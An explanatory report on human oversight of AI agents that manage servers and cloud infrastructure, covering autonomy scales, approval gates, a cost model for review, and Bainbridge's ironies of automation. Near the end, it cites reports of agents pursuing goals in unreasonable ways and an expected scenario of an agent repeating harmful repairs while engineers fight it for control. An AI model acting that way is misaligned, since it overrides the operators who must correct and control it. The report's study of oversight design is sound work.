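# Human Oversight and Full Automation in AI-Managed Computing Infrastructure

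## What is being controlled, and where a person can stand

Computing infrastructure consists of the servers, networks, storage, power and cooling that software services run on, along with the software that manages this equipment. Programs already do much of that management without human approval. They decide which server runs a job, how much memory the job gets and when a crashed machine restarts. Companies have recently begun to give such work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. Human oversight is the part people keep in these decisions, from approving every action to setting limits beforehand. Under full automation, nobody approves or watches each action, though people may still have set the software's limits.

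This report concerns decisions in the control plane, the software that changes the state of infrastructure, rather than in the software that serves users. The control plane starts servers, moves jobs and installs new versions. A wrong command to it can make a search engine unavailable to every user, which does more harm than a wrong answer to one search.

### A server pool runs short of memory

Suppose an online shop runs its payment service on forty interchangeable servers, and memory use starts to climb on all of them. Software or people have to notice the problem, find its cause, choose a fix, approve it and carry it out.

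Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) trace an incident of this kind in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. A new release of the payment software stores data for reuse in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills, the program keeps stalling while it looks for space to free, and payments slow down. When the checkout software gets no answer in time, it sends its requests again. The extra traffic slows everything further, until the service misses its service-level objective, the target its owners set for speed or availability, and shoppers abandon their orders.

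Monitoring software continually reads memory use and response times and raises an alert when either crosses a threshold. The shop now has an incident, which Zhao and colleagues define as an interval in which a service violates or credibly threatens one of its objectives. Diagnosis is harder than detection because retries and queues can make the service affected by a fault look worse than the one that caused it. Here the checkout appears broken, but the fault is in payments. The survey defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which in this case is the release with its unlimited cache.

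Restarting the servers a few at a time empties the cache, and response times recover for a while, but the fault remains and memory fills again. Adding servers also helps only temporarily. Both are mitigations, actions that stop the harm to users whether or not they fix its cause. A rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, removes the cause. But when dozens of changes have followed in quick succession, a rollback can also remove bug fixes and security patches made since, as Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's practice. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, and a site reliability engineer is responsible for keeping a large software service working.

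An engineer who has to approve the rollback will want to know its blast radius, meaning how much of the system and how many users it could harm if it is wrong. An action's name is a poor guide to its blast radius. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Attaching a disk to a rented virtual machine leaves the machine running. Changing the same machine from the "standard" type to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider can take back, destroys the machine and creates another, though a user might expect this change to happen live as well. A dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it, can reveal the difference in time. A guardrail is a fixed software rule that blocks or limits an action, whoever requests it, without anyone having to pay attention at that moment. For example,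 it might forbid restarting more than four of the forty servers at once.

After someone approves the rollback, the control plane reinstalls the old release server by server. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues in the services that depend on it have returned to an acceptable state. Operators often judge the whole sequence by mean time to mitigate (MTTM), the average time from the start of an incident to the end of its effect on users.

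### IBM's control loop

The plan to hand this sequence to software is older than language models. In 2001 IBM launched a programme called autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. The company feared that its customers' systems were becoming too complex to run. *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003), IBM's overview, attributed about 40 percent of outages to operator error. Ganek and Corbi blamed these errors on the need to make decisions within seconds about systems that were too difficult to understand, rather than on poor training.

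*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes a system in which each managed element, which may be a single processor or a whole service, has a program called an autonomic manager. The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes the plan, then repeats the cycle. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge. For the payment service, the manager would read the memory figures, match the start of the climb to the new release, plan a rollback and perform it. The shared knowledge would include the release history and a map of the dependencies between services.

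Their own example is close to this one. An accounting system installs an upgrade made up of five modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the logs and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault, and sends a ticket to a developer, who fixes the module. The developer is the only person involved, and nobody approves the rollback.

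In this scheme, people also act before anything goes wrong, by supplying the policies, which are the goals and constraints that govern the managers' actions. A policy can be a rule, such as "restart a server when its memory use passes 90 percent", or a utility function, a formula that scores the possible states of the system so that the software can look for a better one. Kephart and Chess expected this arrangement to reduce human error greatly, but also to "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make" in setting the goals. For example, if someone types 9 percent instead of 90, the software will keep restarting healthy servers, faster than any operator could. Kephart and Chess added that such errors would be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system only indirectly.

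They expected people to hand over control gradually. Automation would first collect information for administrators, later suggest courses of action, and take lower-level decisions only as the technology improved and people came to trust it more. Ganek and Corbi divided the same path into five levels. At the third, "predictive", the system recommends actions and staff approve and start them. At the fourth, "adaptive", the system acts and staff check its performance against service agreements. At the fifth, business policy governs the system. Most of the scales that engineers have since drawn up for AI agents follow the same general progression.

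### In, on and out of the loop

An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action waits for a person's yes or no. In IBM's loop it would stand between planning and executing. Three terms describe where the person is:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. The engineer reads the proposed rollback and accepts or refuses it.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The rollback begins, and the engineer can halt it after the third server.
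- With the human out of the loop, the system acts with no person approving or watching each action, though people may have set its limits. The engineer reads about the rollback the next morning, or never.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, sets conditions for these positions. A person in the loop must be shown the evidence and its uncertainty before approving an action, and should form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. When the person is on the loop, the system may take only reversible actions with contained consequences, within limits that people have authorised in advance, and somebody audits a sample of those actions afterwards.

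The condition about reversibility matters because some actions finish before an engineer can interrupt them. Rolling back forty servers takes long enough for a watching engineer to stop it. Restarting one server may be over before anyone has read the notice, so the engineer can only undo it. If the system deletes data that has no backup, the engineer cannot even undo the deletion, and a human on the loop can only witness it.

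None of these terms measures how capable a system is. Zhao and colleagues distinguish capability from authority, which is what a system is permitted to do. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, 14 were copilots, which advise a person who does the work, and six were investigators, which could read data but not change anything. Only two could change the system they managed, both within tight restrictions. The audit graded each system by the behaviour its developers had evaluated, so the counts reflect published evidence better than what companies run. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the distinction to organisations, arguing that the autonomy an organisation allows depends on how much accountability it is willing to assume, and that judging that autonomy means looking at procedures and surroundings as well as the model.

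A more capable system can have less authority to act. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) divides the history of cloud network operations into five generations. In the third, fixed rules of the form "on this event, under this condition, do that" run within bounds without human approval. In the fourth, AI analyses the problem and recommends a remedy, and a person decides. One likely reason for the difference is that an engineer can read all of a short rule before switching it on, which nobody can do with a language model. In a post that accompanied Google's white paper and is also titled *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser write that the company tracks levels of autonomy because AI-based systems are very powerful and not always deterministic. They also see no need to replace a process that conventional automation already handles well.

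### Four functions that software can take over separately

Handling a problem involves several tasks, from noticing it to fixing it, and software can automate each to a different degree. Early scales of automation obscured this. The best known, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, had a single sequence of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the person. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.

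*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions match the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of IBM's loop quite closely, although the model grew out of research on human operators in fields such as air traffic control. IBM's loop describes how a program works, while the four functions help a designer decide how much of each job to leave to a person.

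Two teams could both call their handling of the memory problem "half automated" and mean opposite things. In one, software gathers the figures and identifies the faulty release, and an engineer decides whether to roll back and types the commands. In the other, an engineer reads the logs, finds the release and decides, then runs a single command that rolls back all forty servers. The first engineer might trust a wrong diagnosis. The second has to find the cause under pressure but avoids the risk of mistyping one of many commands. Parasuraman and colleagues argued for care in choosing what to automate because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

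### Google's five levels

Google's scale, described by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, also goes function by function, showing whether a human or automation performs each of five functions at each level from L0 to L4. The functions include actuating, which means carrying out a change, and self-directing, which means putting together a sequence of steps and changing it based on the results.

| Function | L0, manual | L1, assisted | L2, partial | L3, high | L4, full |
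|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Investigate | Person | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Approve | Person | Person | Person | Software | Software |
| Actuate | Person | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Self-direct | Person | Person | Person | Person | Software |

The white paper's table and written definitions are not quite consistent. The table's third column is headed "Mitigate", but the definitions refer to approval, which is what distinguishes the levels. The definitions also describe L0 as wholly human and introduce automatic monitoring at L1, while the table includes it from L0. The table is closer to how operations teams work, since any alerting system monitors automatically.

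In the payment case, the engineer at L0 receives an alert, reads graphs and logs, comes to suspect the release, decides to roll it back and types the commands. At L1 the alert includes a hypothesis that memory began to climb shortly after the new release. The engineer checks it, decides what to do and still types the commands. At L2 the engineer receives a complete plan and approves or rejects it, and software carries it out if approved. L1 and L2 differ in only one cell of the table, but the engineer's job changes from devising a remedy to judging one.

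L3 covers specific, well-defined scenarios. If "memory growth that begins with a release" is one of them, the software rolls back the release without approval, and the engineer may get a notice. If the rollback does not help, a person takes over, because at L3 people still handle new situations that take several steps to resolve. At L4, the software would detect that memory was still climbing, reverse any step that had made matters worse, and keep trying other fixes until the service was stable.

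The scale records who approves actions, but not whether anyone is monitoring the system. An L3 system has a human on the loop when an engineer is watching it, but not when its notifications go to an unread inbox. The L3 definition allows both cases. It mentions that humans are "often notified" but relies mainly on technical controls for safety.

Google does not treat human approval as permanent either. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give two situations for using L2: a safety check has failed, or engineers need a short period to gain trust in the safeguards. They call the step from L2 to L3 critical and require evidence of high precision and reliability before a system takes it, in proportion to the risk of letting the system act unsupervised.

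### The same level on a shared cluster

The ZGCM Team (2026), in *ZGCM-1*, used a different five-level scale for work that included managing a computing cluster. The team, at two institutes in Zhongguancun, trained a language model with about seven billion parameters and had AI agents help at every stage, including submitting jobs to the cluster and diagnosing their failures. It then wrote criteria for eleven kinds of task. For managing the cluster they run as follows:

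- L1: people allocate resources and maintain the machines, and AI suggests commands or explains a failure.
- L2: AI runs predefined routines, such as queueing jobs and retrying failed ones.
- L3: AI balances workloads, isolates unhealthy machines and moves jobs, but an action with substantial effects on other tenants, or on resources, needs human approval. Tenants are the users or teams that share the cluster.
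- L4: AI forecasts demand, adjusts capacity and recovers from failures within objectives and limits that people have set.
- L5: AI also identifies what to improve, across several clusters.

Suppose one team's job is using up the memory of a shared machine. At L3 on the ZGCM Team's scale, an agent may move that job elsewhere without asking, but it must wait for a person if the only way to make room is to push out the jobs of six other teams. The need for approval depends on who bears the effect, so the same command may require it in one case and not in another. On Google's scale, L3 is the level at which bounded actions in well-defined scenarios no longer need approval, so a buyer learns very little from a product advertised as having "level 3 autonomy". Part of the mismatch arises because Google numbers its levels from zero and the ZGCM Team from one. *Agentic Architecture of Information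 Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also starts at zero, and like Google it has a human in the loop at level 2 and lets the system act by itself at level 3, within predefined, reversible scopes. Renumbering does not remove the whole difference, because the ZGCM Team's third level mixes free and gated actions, while Google's third level, L2, requires approval for any plan. Google's scale also has no counterpart to the ZGCM Team's L5, at which a system forms its own objectives.

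Written criteria did not produce agreement either. Nine core contributors to the model rated the autonomy the agents had reached in managing the cluster. Six chose L4, two L3 and one L2, and the team then settled on L3 by consensus. The ZGCM Team presents these ratings as judgements, not standardised measurements. Across all eleven tasks, its consensus ratings ranged from L2 for designing the model's architecture to L4 for deploying models. The team concluded that autonomy is better described task by task than by one level for a whole workflow.

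### How much one approval covers

Even a task is a coarse unit, since managing a cluster includes both reading a log and shutting down a machine. Approvals also differ in how much each one covers.

At the most detailed level of control, a person approves individual actions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that work on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. A gateway holds the agent's command and shows a human reviewer who requested the command, the reason, its exact arguments and the changes that a dry run predicts. The approval expires and is valid only for that command, so approval to restart server 12 does not permit the agent to restart server 13.

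A person can also approve a class of actions in advance. The same design sorts commands by what they do and where they run. "Staging" is a test copy of the live system, and "production" is the live system.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
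| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

A numerical range is coarser still. The shop's engineers might set limits of thirty and sixty payment servers once, and the software then adds and removes servers without asking until it reaches a limit. In the coarsest arrangement, people approve only the policy and keep a stop button. *Separating Capability from Permission* makes this its highest level, where people define and authorise the policy and its boundaries before operation begins, and the agents run by themselves within them. Google's engineers have what the white paper calls a "Red Button", which pauses every agent's actions at once.

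A coarse approval saves attention, but it works only if someone has defined the class or range well. A class named "edit a machine's settings" would allow both of the Azure changes that Yang and colleagues describe, the harmless disk and the switch that destroys the machine. An action's risk also depends on circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking a group of servers out of the flow of traffic. This may be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak, so a permission that names only the action will be too loose at some times or too strict at others.

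For these reasons, a single system can operate at several levels. The agent on the payment service might read every metric without supervision, restart one server and send a notice, add servers up to the limit of sixty, wait for an engineer before rolling back the release, and have no means of deleting the order database. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to alerts, already operates at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer has to accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. A separate safety layer can move a request from L3 back to L2 when the risk looks high.

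## When human review pays: the theoretical arguments

An approval gate is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the delay and labour it adds. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Using expected value, they multiply the harm from each possible mistake by its probability, add up the results for the person and for the machine, and choose the one with the lower total. The calculation requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine miss real failures and raise false alarms, and the harms and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

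As an invented example, suppose that on any night the online shop's payment servers have a 1 percent chance of starting to run out of memory. An automatic detector misses 10 percent of these failures and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet nights. An engineer watching the graphs misses 20 percent of the failures but raises a false alarm on only 1 percent of quiet nights. If a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm $1,000, the detector's mistakes cost about $150 a night on average and the engineer's about $210, so the detector is the better choice. If a miss costs only $20,000, the detector's average falls to about $70 and the engineer's to about $50, so the engineer is the better choice, even though their error rates haven't changed.

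Sheridan and Parasuraman compare giving a task to a person with giving it to software. At an approval gate, both work on the same decision, one after the other, and the service may be failing in the meantime.

### The cost of one approval

Suppose an agent proposes to roll back the payment software and an engineer has to approve it. Eight quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the proposed action is harmful
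- d, the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action
- L, the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- c, the cost of each minute of waiting
- T, the number of minutes the action waits
- r, the cost of the reviewer's time
- f, the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action
- M, the loss from refusing a good action

If the agent acts without asking, its mistakes cost p·L on average. With a gate, the company pays c·T + r every time. A harmful action still gets through with probability p·(1 − d) and costs L, and the reviewer refuses a good action with probability (1 − p)·f, which costs M. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both totals leaves a simple rule. Review lowers the expected cost when

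**p·d·L > c·T + r + (1 − p)·f·M**

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

In an example with invented numbers, an urgent rollback has a 2 percent chance of being harmful (p = 0.02), and a harmful one costs $500,000. The reviewer stops 60 percent of harmful actions (d = 0.6) and refuses 5 percent of good ones (f = 0.05). The wait is ten minutes, at $500 a minute. The reviewer's time costs $50, and refusing a good rollback costs $2,000. On average, review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $6,000. It costs $5,000 for the wait, $50 for the reviewer and 0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $98 for good rollbacks refused, a total of $5,148.

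The $852 gain from review becomes a loss if the reviewer catches fewer than about 51 percent of harmful actions, the wait exceeds 11.7 minutes, or the chance of harm is below about 1.7 percent.

### Reversibility, urgency and blast radius

The table keeps the same reviewer, the same 2 percent chance of harm and the same cost of a wrong refusal. Only the loss and the cost of waiting change. These amounts are also invented.

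| Action | Loss if harmful | Cost of waiting | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent rollback on all forty servers | $500,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $5,148 |
| The same rollback on four servers | $50,000 | $5,000 | $600 | $5,148 |
| Non-urgent deletion of order data, no backup | $5 million | $0 | $60,000 | $148 |
| The same deletion, with a tested backup | $2,000 | $0 | $24 | $148 |

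Reversibility changes L, the loss from a mistake. When the data has no backup, review pays even if the reviewer stops only one harmful deletion in a hundred, because that still saves $1,000. When the data has a tested backup, a mistake costs only the work of restoring it, so asking for approval costs more than it saves.

L also depends on the blast radius. If software limits the agent to rolling back four servers before it checks the result, that limit provides most of the protection a reviewer would, as long as the harm stays on those four servers. But if the old release writes to a shared database in a format that the new one cannot read, the first server rolled back can damage data that all forty use, and L is still $500,000.

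Waiting does more harm when a decision is urgent. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes an extreme case, in which an engine alert sounds while an aircraft is accelerating for take-off. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and start braking if necessary. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki modelled the expected loss and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide well below V1, and the computer should decide just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

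An infrastructure team can arrange a similar handover by giving an engineer two minutes to object before the software acts. This is the sixth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant in which this level gave the shortest expected completion time. The seventh level, where the computer acts and then informs people, put the least load on the operators' attention. Such a time limit caps T, but the software acts if nobody objects, so d is zero whenever the engineer is asleep.

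The rule also applies when an engineer watches the rollback instead of approving it first. The rollback then starts immediately, which removes the $5,000 cost of waiting. If the other numbers stay the same, an engineer who stops just over 10 percent of harmful rollbacks early enough to avoid the loss is worth as much as an approval step that stops 60 percent. But when an action finishes in a second, the engineer may not be able to stop even 10 percent in time.

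Approval also has to be weighed against automated checks. *CASEL* (2026), a design for AI agents that carry out long tasks, multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by its consequences, as the rule does, and then chooses among six options: act directly, verify the action, try it in an isolated copy of the system, ask for clarification, request approval or refrain. Each option leaves some chance of failure and takes different amounts of computing and people's time. In the rollback example, suppose a dry run costs almost nothing and catches half of the harmful actions. The chance of harm then falls to 1 percent, so review saves only $3,000 and no longer justifies the $5,000 wait. Even $3,000 is optimistic, because a reviewer who relies on the dry run's output will probably miss many of the harmful actions that the dry run missed.

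### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the reviewer's skill is independent of the agent's mistakes, but in practice both often depend on the same information. If a faulty sensor makes a healthy release look broken, the agent proposes a rollback and the engineer, looking at the same graph, approves it. Suppose half of the harmful rollbacks come from misleading data, and the reviewer stops only 20 percent of those but 60 percent of the rest. The average falls to 40 percent, and review saves $4,000 but costs $5,148. A company that tested the reviewer only on obvious blunders would not discover this lower average.

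Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor as observers of partly correlated, noisy signals. The monitor raises an alert, and the person confirms or rejects it. They found that setting the alert threshold to suit the monitor alone, as designers usually do, does not give the best performance for the pair, because the result depends heavily on how the person responds to alerts. An agent that proposes a repair whenever its confidence reaches 60 percent might do well by itself but badly with an engineer who has learned to ignore it.

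A reviewer can even lower accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for passing a model's uncertain predictions to a person that accounts for the cost of review and the reviewer's errors. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases passed on. In the paper's environmental case study, the predicted break-even accuracy for a reviewer was 93.05 percent, and the measured one was between 90 and 95 percent. A reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time would have made the predictions less accurate, but could still save money by catching the most expensive errors. The derivation assumes that a reviewer's errors are independent of the correct answer, which would not hold for the faulty sensor.

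Workload changes several terms in the rule at once. Suppose one engineer takes five minutes on average to handle a request, and both arrivals and handling times vary randomly. In the standard single-queue model, the average time from request to answer at six requests an hour is ten minutes, the figure in the rollback example. At ten requests an hour the average is thirty minutes, and the wait alone costs $15,000. Requiring approval for harmless actions therefore delays urgent repairs, unless urgent requests are handled first.

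The engineer may also read less carefully when the queue is long. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex. Like *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, it has software allow or block many actions beforehand, in this case according to their reversibility and impact, so fewer requests reach a person. Under the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral*, a limited number of reviews go to the cases with the largest expected saving, and reviewing stops when the next review would cost more than it saves.

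How much to leave unreviewed also depends on whether errors feed into later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and k is the cost of reviewing it. If errors do not propagate, the best policy is to review everything when h exceeds k and nothing otherwise. If errors do propagate, each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as the unreviewed share grows. When h is below k, the best unreviewed share is then (k − h)/(2βh), where β measures how strongly errors propagate, provided the result is no more than 1. In the model's example, where harm is a third of the review cost, the best share is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. For the payment agent, this could justify reviewing a sample of restarts even though reviewing any single restart would cost more than it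 saves. The formula leaves out reviewers' mistakes, which would weaken the case for review.

Often nobody knows p. Suppose the shop has records of 200 similar rollbacks, of which four did harm. The observed rate is 2 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 percent. Review of the urgent rollback saves $1,500 at the bottom of that range and $15,000 at the top. It costs about $5,150 in both cases, so the records don't show whether review saves more than it costs. The rate can also rise without warning, which Tan et al. call "silent reliability degradation". Operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their other work.

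A good estimate of p matters much less for the deletion without a backup. Review is worthwhile there if the chance of harm is above about one in 20,000, so a company can require approval without knowing p precisely. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when users should confirm the steps of a long task, counting only the time involved. It suggests that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

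Minimising average cost may also be the wrong goal. Under the rule, a 2 percent chance of losing $500,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000, but a small company might survive only the $10,000 loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. A company that could not survive a particular loss has reason to pay for review, or to forbid the action, even when automation costs less on average.

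### Bainbridge's ironies

The reviewer's skill also depends on how much work the company has already automated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using process plants and aircraft cockpits as examples. She starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The designers' own mistakes can become a major source of operating problems. The designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

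People who run an automated system usually still have to monitor it and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge noted that experienced plant operators move a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The ability to diagnose faults also fades, because people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they develop diagnostic knowledge by acting and seeing the results.

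The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. An engineer is in this position when an alert wakes them at three in the morning and they have not performed a rollback for a year.

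Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

An approval gate avoids part of this problem because each request calls the engineer's attention to a particular decision, but the engineer still faces what Bainbridge called an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it can decide faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria, and then asks a person to check that its decisions are correct. The person cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. If the company automated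 the decision because human judgement was inadequate for it, the person has no good basis for judging the outcome either.

Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. In the payment example, software that adds servers as memory fills will keep response times normal, so the service looks healthy to the engineer until the software reaches its limit of sixty servers. By then, there is little time left for a repair. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor what they control for unusual changes.

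The remedies have ironies too. Companies train operators to follow written procedures, then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures do not cover. Simulators let operators practice handling rare events, but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that former manual operators were supervising the automation of the time with skills that later operators would lack.

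Bainbridge still wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Where shutting down was simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they could follow, even if these were less efficient. To maintain skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

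These points undermine the assumption that d stays the same as the agent improves. If the chance of harm in the urgent rollback falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, review saves $3,000. If reviewers then see so few harmful proposals that they stop only 40 percent of them, review saves $2,000. Better automation can therefore reduce the value of a gate both by making fewer mistakes and by giving reviewers less practice at catching them. Experiments on supervisors have measured the size of this second effect in several settings.

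Bainbridge's examples predate the public internet, but a 2012 review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added one from cloud computing, where resources are so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures, and the resulting systems may be less dependable.

### The substitution myth

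The obvious way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. A 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, included a list of eleven statements comparing the two, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and powerfully, performing routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once. Engineers later named such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

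Under the list, software would monitor memory in the payment incident and an engineer would handle diagnosis. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected that this treats people and machines as interchangeable parts with fixed strengths, an assumption known as the substitution myth. Like Parasuraman and colleagues, they pointed out that automation changes people's work, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore thought designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of who does what.

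Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, applied this to software operations. Automation creates new work, such as finding out what the automation is doing, and can make it harder for people to affect the system directly. An engineer who used to roll back a release by hand might now first have to read the agent's plan, check whether the agent is still running, and stop it from repeating a command, none of which were steps in the manual rollback.

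De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a simple, broadly accurate description of what companies automate. People tend to hand over a task when a machine does it better. They complain that theories of cooperation do not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. They also show that the 1951 report was less naive than its reputation suggests. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and it warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill. Fitts later called trying to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

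De Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list is strongest for routine work, where machines have kept their advantage since 1951. It is weaker for the tasks the list assigns to people. In 2011 they wrote that people in highly automated systems still did the inductive reasoning and improvisation, as the list predicted. AI agents now infer the causes of failures from incomplete evidence, which is inductive reasoning, so a division of labour based on those tasks would already be out of date.

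A company still has to decide whether the agent may roll back the release by itself, and a cost rule helps. Dekker and Woods's objection concerns the numbers used in the rule. If the company measures how well engineers diagnose failures by hand and uses the result as their skill at reviewing an agent's diagnoses, it assumes that the job has not changed. It needs to measure reviewers after introducing the agent, and again as their habits change.

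### Should an agent take the first call?

In August 2026, two software engineers drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argued that an agent should be the first to respond to every alert and have a tool for paging a person. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

Tane argues that the usual way of running software exists to ration human attention. Engineers set alert thresholds high because waking someone is disruptive, so they ignore weak signals, such as a 3 percent rise in the slowest response times. If agents can investigate cheaply, a team can run thousands of checks instead of fifty. The agents close false alarms and record their reasoning. When a problem is real, they test several explanations in parallel, then either fix the problem or page an engineer with the evidence they have gathered.

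Tane keeps people in some decisions. The preferred result of an investigation is a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or refuses. But Tane's diagram also allows a fix by "automation", without specifying which actions need no approval. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a working version of the first step, in which its Claude model checks alerts about the company's software build and release process and uses written criteria to decide whether each alert can wait until morning.

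A day later Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied with an argument from Ashby's law, the cybernetic principle that a controller must be more complex the more states of a system it has to handle. A rule that restarts a server at 90 percent memory may help with a slow leak, but it doesn't help with a surge of repeated requests, and it makes matters worse if restarting triggers the surge. An AI agent has enough possible responses to deal with all three, so Hochstein expects agents to succeed in many incidents.

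The same complexity makes an agent's behaviour hard for people to predict. Hochstein points to security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways that a human colleague would have considered unreasonable. Hochstein most fears that an agent will misunderstand a failure, make the system worse by trying to repair it, and try again, with people joining only after several attempts. They would have to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair and what the agent is still doing, and they may have to fight the agent for control.

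Tane and Hochstein both expect agents to resolve many ordinary incidents, but they disagree about the rest. Tane expects an agent to recognise a new kind of problem and call someone, whereas Hochstein expects it to sometimes act first. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how often agents make an incident worse before paging anyone, and how much damage that does.

An agent that resolves most incidents faster than a person can still lose money overall if its rare failures are expensive enough. As a hypothetical example, suppose each minute of an incident costs $500 and the agent usually resolves incidents twenty minutes sooner than a person would, saving $10,000 each time. If a failed repair adds $2 million to the cost of an incident, letting the agent act first saves money only if such failures occur in fewer than about one incident in 200. A team would need to see about 600 consecutive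 incidents without such a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was that low.

Tane suggests a trial that a team can start at once. The team gives an agent read access to logs and metrics, points it at the noisiest alert, and has it post its conclusions before any engineer looks. For two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer concludes anything the agent did not. This could show that the agent is useful for sorting a common alert. It cannot test Hochstein's fear, because an agent with only read access cannot make an incident worse, and two weeks of one noisy alert will probably contain no unfamiliar failure. Engineers who have already read the agent's conclusion may also simply agree with it, so a better trial would have them write down their own diagnosis first.

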